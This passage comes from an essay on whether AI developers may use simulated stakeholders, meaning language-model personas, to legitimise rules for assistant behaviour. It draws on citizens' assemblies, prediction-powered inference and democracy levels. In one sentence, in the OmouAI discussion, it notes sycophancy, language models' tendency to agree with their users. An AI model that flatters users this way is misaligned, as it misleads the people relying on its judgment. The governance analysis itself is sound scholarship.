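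Both companies released their data, so an outsider can redo parts of the analysis. Anthropic also published a long list of its judgment calls and wrote that reasonable people could disagree with its moderation. OpenAI describes the Spec as a tool for accountability because a published rule lets people tell whether a model's behavior is a bug or something the company intended. The sister could use such a document to learn that the assistant's silence was policy, but it would not oblige anyone to reply to her. No participant in either exercise could make the company running it reconsider.

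So the defender is largely right about these two exercises. They gave the companies evidence about opinion, but not the right to impose a rule. Anthropic hasn't announced that the public chose Claude's values, and if it had, the announcement would have been as false as the developer's. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and one of the constitution's outside reviewers, noted at a public event that Anthropic has been open about this not being a constitution "flowing from the governed", according to the Harvard Gazette.

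### Whether outsiders should obey a panel

Either company could go further and promise to obey a panel of citizens. Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that people outside the panel would then have a different complaint. The members of such a panel, or mini-public, resemble the population when they arrive. They then hear experts and argue with one another, and many change their minds, which is the point of convening them. By the end they no longer think like the rest of the population. Their verdict shows what others might have concluded after the same preparation. If it binds people who haven't had that preparation, they must obey without having weighed the reasons, which Lafont calls blind deference.

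Maria can't solve the problem by trusting the members who are most like her. Suppose 62 of 100 members support the developer's rule after discussion and 38 oppose it. She knows some members shared her outlook at the start, but she can't tell whether they ended up among the 62 or the 38.

Defenders of mini-publics answer that people defer to strangers all the time, and that hardly anyone reads the laws a parliament passes. Lafont thinks the cases differ because voters choose politicians partly for their known views and can remove them later. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren suggested a better answer in 2012. Citizens can treat a mini-public as a trusted source of information and still make up their own minds, much as they might when relying on a friend who has studied the question and has nothing to gain.

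The difficulty also mostly disappears when the panel only recommends. In 2016 and 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair considered Ireland's constitutional restriction on abortion. Its recommendations had no legal force. A parliamentary committee examined them, and in 2018 about two thirds of voters approved a change to the constitution. Lafont accepts this sort of use, and welcomes mini-publics that contest a law, warn about a neglected problem or start a wider debate.

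Her argument helps the defender of simulation up to a point. Maria could learn what people conclude after hearing the arguments from either a real panel or a perfect simulation of a national discussion, but she would not have heard the arguments herself. If that makes it wrong to bind her to the simulation's conclusion, it is also wrong to bind her to the panel's. But the defenders' answers are much stronger for a panel than for a simulation. Maria can ask a panel member why he changed his mind, and he has no reason to protect the developer. A persona can produce an explanation too, but Maria would have to get it from the company whose rule she is questioning.

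A company has no electorate, so it can't hold a referendum as Ireland did. Landemore proposes a slower substitute with three tiers. Language models would first question hundreds of millions of real users about what they want from AI and draft a minimal statement within months. People would then correct the draft through online discussions, and finally citizens' assemblies around the world could amend or replace it. Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. The drafting models could also bias the result, and she cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that some models are more secular or individualist than any society in a survey of 88 countries. The main difference between her proposal and the developer's method is that real people supply the content in every tier.

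### What a thousand real people can still do

Suppose the developer surveys 1,000 real people and treats their answers only as evidence. A perfect simulation would have given it the same answers for very little money. The remaining difference is that the real people can act without anyone instructing them to.

Real people can refuse to answer, and if many did, the developer would have no result to announce. A persona answers whatever staff ask, as often as they ask it, so the developer could try twenty wordings of its question in an afternoon and publish the one that got the most favorable result. Asking real people twenty times would cost about twenty times as much as asking them once, and a survey company and thousands of participants would know about it.

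Real people can also surprise the organizers. Anthropic's participants proposed that AI should be an ordained minister and that it should have emotion. A perfect simulation would produce equally odd ideas, but only when staff ran it. A real participant who thinks of a better objection after the session can still send it to the company or to a newspaper.

Landemore unintentionally gives a good example of why it matters that people can organize. She defends an imperfect global draft by pointing out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion without voiding the constitutions. That correction came largely because women campaigned for decades. If the drafters had consulted accurate simulations of women, they might have written better constitutions, but the simulations would never have formed a suffrage movement when the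 drafters ignored them.

Finally, people who took part can report what happened and disown the result. Zittrain could review Claude's constitution and then tell a packed room what it lacks. Landemore advised OpenAI's 2023 program Democratic Inputs to AI, which paid ten teams to prototype ways of consulting the public, and she now writes that it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. Both criticisms were presumably unwelcome to the companies. A simulated Zittrain might have made the same criticism, but only Anthropic's staff would have read it.

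Zittrain and Landemore are prominent academics, though, and a typical survey respondent has much less power. She gets a small payment, never meets the other respondents and probably never learns what the company did with her answers. OpenAI's participants couldn't have disowned amendments that nobody showed them. When a company surveys strangers and keeps the outcome to itself, they have little more power than personas would. Real participants have a considerable advantage over personas when they know one another, as the members of an assembly do, and when the company shows them the result before it acts.

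### Developers and annotators deciding alone

Developers set most rules for an AI system without a survey, let alone an assembly. The usual alternative to simulation is a staff meeting, or training on the judgments of annotators whom the public never sees. A defender of simulation can accept all the arguments so far and still say that it is better than either.

Simulated stakeholder input may well be a better source of evidence than a staff meeting. But the developer can easily lose as much in accountability as it gains in evidence, because when staff openly adopt a rule, everyone knows they are responsible for it.

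Human annotators are one alternative to simulated stakeholders, but their influence on a model is hard to see. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* contrasts the "opaque choices" of crowdworkers with a written constitution, which the public can read and debate. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, extend this point to simulation, arguing that explicit methods grounded in simulation can be more transparent and easier to contest than the norms that training on human feedback leaves implicit. In their view, a model that developers call "aligned to aggregate preference" follows whichever preferences they happened to sample with their annotation budget.

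They make the claim about simulation in one sentence and don't test it. In support, they cite a survey of the problems with RLHF and the paper that introduced Constitutional AI, neither of which concerns panels of simulated stakeholders. Elsewhere in the paper they recommend simulating many agents to study how values arise, which is different from asking personas to approve a rule. Still, a defender can develop the claim further. Nobody can rerun a staff meeting or put a new question to annotators who left years ago. But if the developer published the prompts, model version and counting script for its simulated panel, a journalist could add an exception for children to the question and see whether the majority held.

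Publication makes it possible to challenge a developer's choices, and a simulation is only one of the things a developer can publish. Claude's constitution and the Model Spec contain no simulated votes, yet they are explicit, and critics contest them line by line. A simulation that the developer keeps secret is no easier to challenge than the annotators' choices. It may be harder, because annotators are real people who can quit or describe their instructions to a reporter. Being able to challenge a rule also doesn't mean that anyone has to respond.

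Kazeev and Phan's main argument is a more serious problem for all sides. They think developers should not align AI to aggregated preferences of any kind, because many widespread preferences are bad. They propose a fixed floor instead. A system should aim to be competent while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful, and should adapt to people's differing values only above that floor. On democratic legitimacy, they reply that majorities have often endorsed exclusion and discrimination, so a legitimate process doesn't guarantee good norms. The objector can agree, since having a right to decide is different from deciding well.

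The floor doesn't settle the developer's question, however, because an assistant can be accurate, honest, lawful and competent whether or not it volunteers its views on abortion. Kazeev and Phan reserve a wide band for disagreements like this, where no external standard favors either side, and they accept that the band's boundaries are open to debate. They want developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. Somebody also has to make the choices within the band, and the same process would be a good way to handle them.

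### People who cannot take part

Kazeev and Phan worry about several widespread preferences, including the belief that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Citing UNICEF, they say about 30% of adults worldwide hold this belief. If a developer asked the public whether an assistant should help parents who want to smack a toddler, everyone who answered would be someone who might smack a child, and toddlers would have no vote. Future generations are also missing from decisions that will shape the world they live in.

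The procedural legitimacy objection is weaker for young children and people not yet born, because they can't consent to a rule, argue against it or question the person who wrote it. A simulation of them only replaces another person's guess about their interests, and a well-informed model's guess might be more accurate than a product manager's.

In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to discuss its plans as if they were living in 2060. They had to guess the views of people they couldn't consult, which is also the task given to a simulated persona. An objector who thinks the exercise was worthwhile can't reject a simulation of future people merely because those people are absent.

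Fewer people are truly unable to take part than it seems, though. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child gives every child who can form a view the right to express it in matters that affect them, and requires adults to give it weight according to the child's age and maturity. Maria's teenage daughter may disagree with her mother. Perhaps she wants to ask the assistant about abortion because she doesn't want to ask at home. A developer could hear from teenagers, with suitable safeguards, so the objection applies in full if the developer simulates them instead.

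Even a perfectly accurate simulation of future people may not settle which rule a developer should choose, because what people think in 2060 will depend partly on the assistants they grew up with. Whether today's developer trains its assistant to volunteer moral views or to stay silent, the adults of 2060 may be used to that behavior and approve of it. A perfect simulation could correctly show that each rule would win a large majority among the people it had helped to form. The developer could then no longer appeal to their preferences, and would have to decide which kind of people it wanted to help form. The same problem arises for toddlers, who will also grow up with the assistant.

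Someone must therefore answer for what the simulation contributes. This is especially important with absent people, because the ordinary ways of finding a mistake don't work. If staff misrepresent Maria, she may find out and object, but future people can't object to being simulated as lovers of the product, and no survey can show that the simulation was wrong. A developer could use simulated future people to support almost any rule it already wanted.

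Existing institutions appoint an identifiable person to represent people who cannot represent themselves. When a court appoints a guardian to speak for a child in a lawsuit, the guardian has to persuade a judge, and the other parties can challenge what the guardian says. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review how public bodies treat the interests of people not yet born and make recommendations to which those bodies must publish a response. Neither has the consent of the people they speak for, but both owe those people a duty, and others can criticize or replace them if they do it badly. Either could use a simulation as one source among others, and would have to defend any conclusions they drew from it under their own name.

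## Deciding what simulation may do in the process

A guardian who consults a simulation has to defend the conclusion as her own. A developer could do the same when it simulates stakeholders who can answer for themselves, but it would need to know which jobs it can safely give to the simulation. To tell evidential from authorising use, it can ask whether a correct result would be just as useful whoever had produced it. If so, the use is evidential.

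The table sorts six tasks this way. Choosing between drafts can go either way.

| Task | Use | Human step | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing question wording | Evidential | A researcher sifts the criticisms and tries the revised question on real people | Every revision happens to raise approval |
| Finding missing arguments | Evidential | Participants add arguments, strike some out and name people who can speak from experience | The participants discuss only arguments that a model wrote |
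| Forecasting objections | Evidential | Staff contact the people expected to object and ask what the forecast missed | Staff have prepared rebuttals but have contacted nobody |
| Extending a real sample | Evidential | A random sample of real people answers the same question | The developer counts personas as participants |
| Choosing between drafts | Evidential if it shortens a list, authorising if it picks the winner | Real people see the discarded drafts and can restore any of them | Nobody outside the company has seen the drafts that lost |
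| Ratifying a rule | Authorising | The people or body entitled to decide cast the votes | The vote could have taken place without any stakeholder knowing |

### Improving the question and the arguments

Testing a question's wording is the safest task for simulation, because the simulated people don't have to be accurate. A question with four incompatible readings is flawed even if a model came up with them. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that runs a draft study on 50 simulated participants, then searches the reasoning the model writes before each answer for signs that participants understood a question differently. One researcher tried it on a survey of women in Ethiopia about digital finance. She had asked whether "the wife" could use her husband's phone, and the tool flagged that this wording didn't fit widows or women who had never married.

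The developer's question has a similar weakness. Two people asked whether an assistant may volunteer its own view on moral questions could both disapprove for opposite reasons, one because they picture an unwanted lecture and the other because they think the assistant would refuse to answer even when asked.

Hazra and colleagues compared the tool with two alternatives on a 42-question survey about AI-generated misinformation. The tool found 82 errors, while a language model that criticized the survey directly, without simulating anyone, found 34. The criticisms were of about the same average quality, but the tool found 49 moderate or serious errors that the direct critique missed, and missed only 11 that the direct critique found. Four of the researchers rated the criticisms themselves. A pilot with real people did worse, but it was a weak comparison because only two of its six participants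 offered any criticism. The tool also tended to overstate how serious the errors were. When 12 researchers used it on their own studies, they lowered its severity rating 199 times and raised it 51 times.

The main danger is that staff will use the same tool to look for the wording that gets the most approval. They can avoid this by reading only the simulated interpretations, not the percentages.

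Finding missing arguments doesn't require accurate personas either, because people can judge an argument on its merits. The agents in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* predicted public opinion badly, but they produced varied arguments on both sides and added more as they talked. The paper doesn't rule out using agents to find arguments, though nobody has yet validated this use.

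An experiment with real discussions gives some support. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), people discussed whether healthcare should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, a model compared the conversation with a list of arguments, and the bot posted one that nobody had raised. This broadened the range of arguments even when participants knew the bot was an AI. But the researchers had compiled the list, so the experiment shows that a model can detect a gap in a discussion, but not whether personas could have come up with the missing argument.

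*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) gives reason to doubt that they could. It reports that groups of language models start with roughly a third of the diversity of views found in human groups, and that giving the models different personas doesn't make them deliberate as people do. A long list of simulated arguments may therefore be mostly familiar ones. Maria's worry about her daughter is probably familiar enough to appear on it. The brother who uses the assistant to polish a threatening letter is a less obvious case, and someone who has received such a letter is more likely to think of it.

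A developer forecasting objections also wants to know who will raise them. *OmouAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a user debates a policy with simulated stakeholders, experts or devil's advocates. All the arguments go into a shared structure, where the user can contest, revise or add to them. Fixed rules then evaluate the arguments against outside goals, such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The design is partly a response to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, so it could help staff who have convinced themselves that a rule is right.

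Somebody still has to choose the goals, and when an objection is only forecast, no real objector is there to say that the company's reply misses the point. The forecast is therefore better used as a list of people to invite. If the simulation predicts that parents of teenagers will object, the developer should talk to parents of teenagers and to teenagers themselves. Rehearsing a meeting with personas is also useful, provided that real people then hold the meeting.

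### Correcting a simulation with real answers

Extending a real sample is different because accuracy matters and the developer can measure it. Suppose the developer keeps its 10,000 personas and also asks 400 real people, chosen at random, about the draft rule. Staff write a persona for each of the 400 in the same way as before, so they have a prediction and a real answer for each person. The model predicts that 61% of the 400 will approve, but only 54% do. It gets 15% of the individual answers wrong.

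Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, explain how to combine the two sources. Their estimate of an average is

estimate = (1/N) × Σ f(X̃) − (1/n) × Σ (f(X) − Y)

The first term is the average prediction for the N people whose real answers are unknown, here the 10,000. The second is the average error for the n people who did answer, here the 400. f(X) is the model's prediction for a person with description X, and Y is that person's real answer, with 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. In percentages, this gives

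62 − (61 − 54) = 55

The same sum can be written as 54 + (62 − 61), so the 62% affects the estimate only through its difference from the 61%. The estimate starts from the real 54% and adds one point, because the model predicts slightly less support for the rule among the 400 than in the wider population. If the model overshot by 20 points in both groups, the estimate would still be 55%.

To find the standard error, the developer needs to know how much the individual errors vary. The model wrongly predicts approval for 44 of the 400 people and wrongly predicts disapproval for 16. That makes 60 errors, or 15%, and a net overshoot of 28 people, or 7%. The variance of the errors is therefore 0.15 − 0.07² = 0.1451. The variance of the 10,000 simulated answers is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356. The standard error is

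√(0.1451 / 400 + 0.2356 / 10,000) = 0.0197

or about 2.0 percentage points. With the 400 interviews alone, it would be √(0.54 × 0.46 / 400) = 0.0249, or about 2.5 points. The usual 95% interval runs from 51.1% to 58.9% with the correction, and from 49.1% to 58.9% without it. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that a majority approves, which the interviews alone wouldn't quite show. To get the same precision without a simulation, it would have to interview about 640 people. The uncorrected personas gave 62% with a margin of only one point either way, so that result was very precise and about seven points too high.

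### When the correction fails

The method depends on several conditions that the developer could easily break, including that the 400 people and the 10,000 descriptions come from the same population. In the running case, staff decided how many personas of each age, region and occupation to write. If they wrote too many young city dwellers, the extra point may reflect the staff's choices rather than public opinion. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) used respondents' profiles from a real Eurobarometer survey, and notes that a study that also invents the profiles would need further checks on whom they represent. The developer should therefore draw its descriptions from census records.

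The real answers used for the correction must also be new to the model. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, show that researchers get confidence intervals that are too narrow when they train a model on the same answers they later use to correct it. They also show that every method gives a biased estimate when people's reasons for not answering are related to what they would have said. The developer could well have this problem, because people who distrust AI are less willing to take part in a process that uses it. If they are also the people who most want the assistant to withhold its opinions, the 54% is too low, and a simulation can't correct it.

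The gain in precision also disappears quickly as individual predictions get worse. If the model got 25% of the answers wrong with the same seven-point overshoot, the standard error would be 2.52 points, slightly more than with no simulation. Park's interview-based twins missed about 31% of answers, though the questions often had more than two options. *PPI++* (2023) reduces this risk by using the data to choose a weight, λ, between 0 and 1 for the predictions. With a weight of 0, the developer ignores the simulation and reports 54%, and with a weight of 1, the developer uses the original formula and reports 55%. For the original error rate of 15%, the best weight is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 54.7% with a standard error of 1.8 points.

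The weight matters a great deal in practice. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested four small language models on one question each about diet, economics and politics. Without correction, the simulations missed the true averages by 35% to 86%, depending on how the researchers built them. Correction with 100 real answers brought the estimates much closer, but with a fixed weight of 1, the corrected estimates were less precise than estimates from the 100 answers alone. With a well-chosen weight they were more precise, by the equivalent of 1% to 7% more interviews on average. Krsteski and colleagues also found that real answers helped more when the researchers saved most of them for the correction instead of using them to train the model.

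The most direct evidence on public surveys is similar. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applied the method to 83 questions from two large American surveys. The best language-model predictions helped as much as adding 2.6% more interviews in one survey and 2.8% in the other. For a survey of 400 people, that is about 11 extra interviews, whereas the running case assumes about 240. Ordinary statistical models trained on earlier waves of the same surveys achieved larger gains of 12.2% and 7.5%.

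One advantage of language models for value-setting is that they can predict answers to questions nobody has asked before. Most questions about how an assistant should behave have no earlier answers to learn from. Wei and Zhu found that one model predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on roughly 1,000 answers to that question. The gains were generally smaller for opinions than for health, though newer models may do better at both.

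A developer with many questions could also concentrate its interviews on those where the model helps least. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) gives the example of a survey that asks whether people would pay $4 more for an oat-milk latte and whether the government should ban gas stoves. If the model captures individual differences on lattes but gives misleading answers about stoves, most of the interviews should cover the stove question. But nobody knows where the model is misleading until some real people have answered both questions.

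### Why the better estimate authorises nothing

The developer now knows more about public opinion, and if it is deciding responsibly it should take the 55% seriously, but it has no more right to impose the rule than before. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.0 points, down from 2.5, which makes it about as informative as a survey of 640 people. If the opinions of 640 people, given to an interviewer who said nothing about a binding vote, wouldn't authorise the rule, then the opinions of 400 people and a calculation can't either.

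The correction also fixes only the average. Krsteski and colleagues point out that such methods guarantee that the corrected estimate is valid, not that each generated answer is. After the correction, the model still has the wrong answer for 15% of people, and Maria may be one of them, so the developer can't use the 55% to say what she would accept. To say what a small group such as parents of teenagers would accept, the developer needs enough real answers from that group to correct its predictions separately.

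### Choosing drafts and ratifying a rule

Simulation can help choose between drafts when there are too many for people to read. Staff might write 20 versions of the rule, estimate how people would rate each one, and give the five highest-rated to a panel of citizens. But whoever shortens the list has considerable influence over the result. If the simulation undervalues an exception for threats because few personas' responses show a need for one, the panel won't get to choose it. The panel should therefore also receive the full list, with the reason for each rejection, and be free to restore any draft.

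Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a fuller scheme for keeping people in charge of machine-written drafts. A language model drafts statements from participants' contributions, and people then ratify or veto each draft. Each draft must include at least one minority criticism and a line listing the conflicts it leaves unresolved. The system also links each clause to the contributions that may have shaped it. It compares their wording, then regenerates the clause without a given contribution to see whether it changes.

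In Zaghouani's scheme, participants can challenge any clause that misrepresents them. Everyone gets at least three challenges a round, and people with less common views get more. For a view shared by a tenth of the participants, the formula gives 3 + 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 4.8 challenges. The scheme is a blueprint for testing, so nobody yet knows how well it works, and the links it draws are only probable. The challenges require real participants, since a simulated persona can't recognize that a draft has distorted its view.

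The best argument for letting a simulation ratify rules is that no panel could vote on Leike's millions of small questions. A panel could instead set general rules, permit the developer to use simulation for a defined class of minor cases, check a random sample of the results, and withdraw permission if it didn't like them. The simulation would apply the panel's instructions, much as annotators on Coyne's extension model apply the designers' preferences, and any authority would come from the panel. Similarly, an AI delegate's vote would count only as far as its owner had authorised it.

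This wouldn't work for the rule about moral views, because the disagreement there is about the general rule itself.

### A process for the developer's rule

A full process for one rule is expensive, so a developer needs a way to decide which rules deserve it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the moral case for sharing power is stronger when a decision leaves third parties better or worse off, when the people affected can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense. A rule about an assistant's tone would rarely qualify, but a rule about moral views might if half a country uses the assistant and many people receive letters it helped to write.

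For that rule, the process could run as follows:

1. *Real people help set the agenda.* The developer announces that it is considering a rule and invites comments. It also convenes a small group that includes parents, teenagers with suitable safeguards, and people who have complained about the assistant. The group can change the question. It might decide that the developer should be asking when the assistant ought to speak up, and whether a threat is such a case.
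2. *Simulation widens the arguments.* Staff use personas to test the wording and to look for arguments and likely objections. They label everything a model wrote. The agenda group removes what is irrelevant and suggests people who could speak from experience.
3. *A random sample answers the question.* The developer publishes both the plain and the corrected estimates.
4. *The developer states what it will do with the panel's conclusion.* It does so in writing before the panel meets, and lists the grounds on which it could refuse.
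5. *A real panel decides or advises.* About 100 people, chosen by lottery, hear the arguments, question witnesses, and choose a draft or write their own. They might see the survey estimate only after their first discussion, so that it doesn't steer them.
6. *The developer publishes its reasons.* It sets out the panel's text, its own decision, any differences between them, and who made each important choice along the way, as Luo and colleagues' preconditions require.
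7. *Someone independent hears challenges.* Anyone the rule affects can complain, whether or not they use the assistant or took part. The person hearing complaints can see the record and order the developer to reconsider.
8. *The rule has a review date.* The developer reviews it after a year, or earlier if enough serious complaints arrive.

The process doesn't ensure that anyone foresees the brother's letter. If nobody does, the sister can use the seventh step, which she didn't have when the developer relied on 10,000 personas. Simulation helps with the second and third steps, but the process could run without it, with a shorter list of arguments and a slightly less precise survey.

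The developer still pays for the process, picks the agenda group and writes the terms, so someone outside the company should oversee the lottery and choose the witnesses. Even then, a critic could fairly ask whether the panel has any power or is only better informed than the staff.

### How much power changes hands

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for answering this, the Democracy Levels, which describes how much of a decision an organization has handed over to a democratic system. The table applies the levels to the developer's rule.

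| Level | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|
| L0 | The developer decides alone |
| L1 | The panel recommends, and the developer interprets the recommendation as it sees fit |
| L2 | The panel writes a rule that takes effect unless the developer amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria set beforehand |
| L3 | The panel's rule binds the developer, provided it is feasible and within the panel's remit |
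| L4 | Binding panels also start automatically, for example before each major release |
| L5 | Democratic institutions also decide when panels meet and how they work |

The developer in the running case began at L0, and the 10,000 personas don't change that. Ovadya and colleagues define a democratic process by a kind of equality among participants at an essential stage, and the simulation had no participants. By that definition, the developer would remain at L0 even if it promised to obey the personas, because it would have handed its power to a script rather than to a group of people. Adding the 400 interviews doesn't obviously raise the level, since the respondents gave opinions but made no collective decision.

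With a real panel, the level depends mostly on the fourth step, in which the developer says what it will do with the result. If the developer promises only to listen, the process reaches L1. Ovadya and colleagues put Anthropic's 2023 experiment with a public constitution at L1, and say it could have been L2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit the results and how it would accept or reject them.

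L2 seems a sensible aim for the developer's rule. The company could refuse a rule that turned out to be dangerous, but it would have to explain why, so it couldn't quietly shelve the panel's text. A binding panel would give the public more power, but it raises Lafont's question of why people outside the panel should obey it. L4 requires the panel that meets on the fixed review date to have binding power, so setting a date isn't enough to reach L4.

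A high level isn't enough. Ovadya and colleagues also judge a process by its quality, the organization's ability to bind itself, and public awareness and trust. They warn that giving more power to a poor process can bind people to a bad decision. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts that part of its work at L4, but Meta didn't design the board to represent the public. A panel of 12 hand-picked customers could operate at L3 and still be a bad way to decide when an assistant should talk about abortion.

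### Keeping disagreement in the rule

A single panel may settle a question too firmly. If 55% of people favor the developer's rule and 45% don't, a published rule that mentions only the winning view misrepresents the public, even when the process was good. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) address this problem for AI models that a country builds for its own public, with Denmark as their example. They want a model's written principles to change through regular public revision and to come in separable parts, each with its source. They also want the principles to include a record of who wrote them and for whom, and to get their legitimacy from the participation of those affected.

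Each provision would be marked as settled, underdetermined or contested. A provision is settled if discussion has produced agreement. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves a matter open until the model is in use, for instance when different countries' laws conflict. A contested provision contains a main text and one or more minority texts, with a note of who proposed each and why. The same body drafts all of these texts so that the minority versions aren't worse written.

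A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement over it survives informed discussion, is shared by a recognizable group rather than scattered individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. Maria's exception for children could qualify if parents of teenagers still wanted it after hearing the other side. The main text would then say that the assistant doesn't volunteer moral views, and a minority text would set out different treatment for children. Beltoft and colleagues leave open how the assistant should handle such a provision. It might describe both positions, follow the main text unless a particular deployment adopts the minority text, or refer the matter to a person.

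Recording Maria's position gives her some accountability, because a later reader can see whether the same group keeps losing, but it gives her no power over the present rule. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They place most public contributions on the "tokenism" rungs of Arnstein's ladder, where people inform a decision without controlling it, and say that someone has to design the procedure before anyone has authorised them to. They think resolving conflicts requires a deliberative body with delegated authority.

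Their test of such a body shows how hard it is to judge who holds power. They ran a computer model in which 1,000 citizens propose and contest provisions and a 50-seat committee decides, with developers holding half the seats. The process reliably kept out most harmful provisions until more than 55% of citizens were pushing them in bad faith. When developers held 75% of the seats, bad-faith citizens could do hardly any harm, and citizens as a whole had very little power. But the model assumes that all the developers are honest, which removes the main worry in the running case, that the company will favor itself.

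A developer that invites challenges needs enough people to read them. In the same model, the committee could handle only 20 items a round, so an average of 465 were still waiting at the end of a run, even when every citizen was honest.

### Announcing the result

Ovadya and colleagues hope their levels will expose organizations that claim to be more democratic than they are. Beltoft and colleagues worry about "participation washing", in which the deciding body ignores what citizens contribute, and admit that it is hard to prevent through design. Careful wording can't prevent it either, but it makes claims about participation easier to check. The simplest test is whether an announcement attributes each step correctly: the model predicted, the respondents answered, the panel recommended or decided, and the developer adopted the result.

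- *Personas only.* Accurate: "We chose this rule. A language model predicted that 62% of people would approve, but we have not asked anyone." Misleading: "A representative sample of 10,000 simulated citizens backed the rule." Personas aren't a sample of the public, however many there are.
- *Personas and interviews.* Accurate: "We interviewed 400 people, and 54% approved. After a statistical adjustment that uses model predictions, we estimate national approval at 55%, give or take four points." Misleading: "More than 10,000 responses show that the public supports the rule."
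- *An advisory panel.* Accurate: "A panel of 100 people chosen by lottery recommended this rule by 58 votes to 42. We adopted it without the exception for children that the panel also asked for, and our reasons are below." Misleading: "This rule was developed with the public." The company could say this truthfully of almost any process, including one in which it rejected most of what the panel wanted.
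- *A panel with power.* Accurate: "The panel wrote this rule. We could have vetoed it on the three grounds we published in March, and we did not." Misleading: "The public decided." Only 100 people did, and Maria may not have been one of them.

In the announcement, the developer should also explain what a model contributed to the panel's briefing, where people can read the arguments it wrote, how they can challenge the rule, and when the developer will review it. If the developer uses the phrase "democratic input", it should also state whether the input could have changed the rule and who made the final decision.
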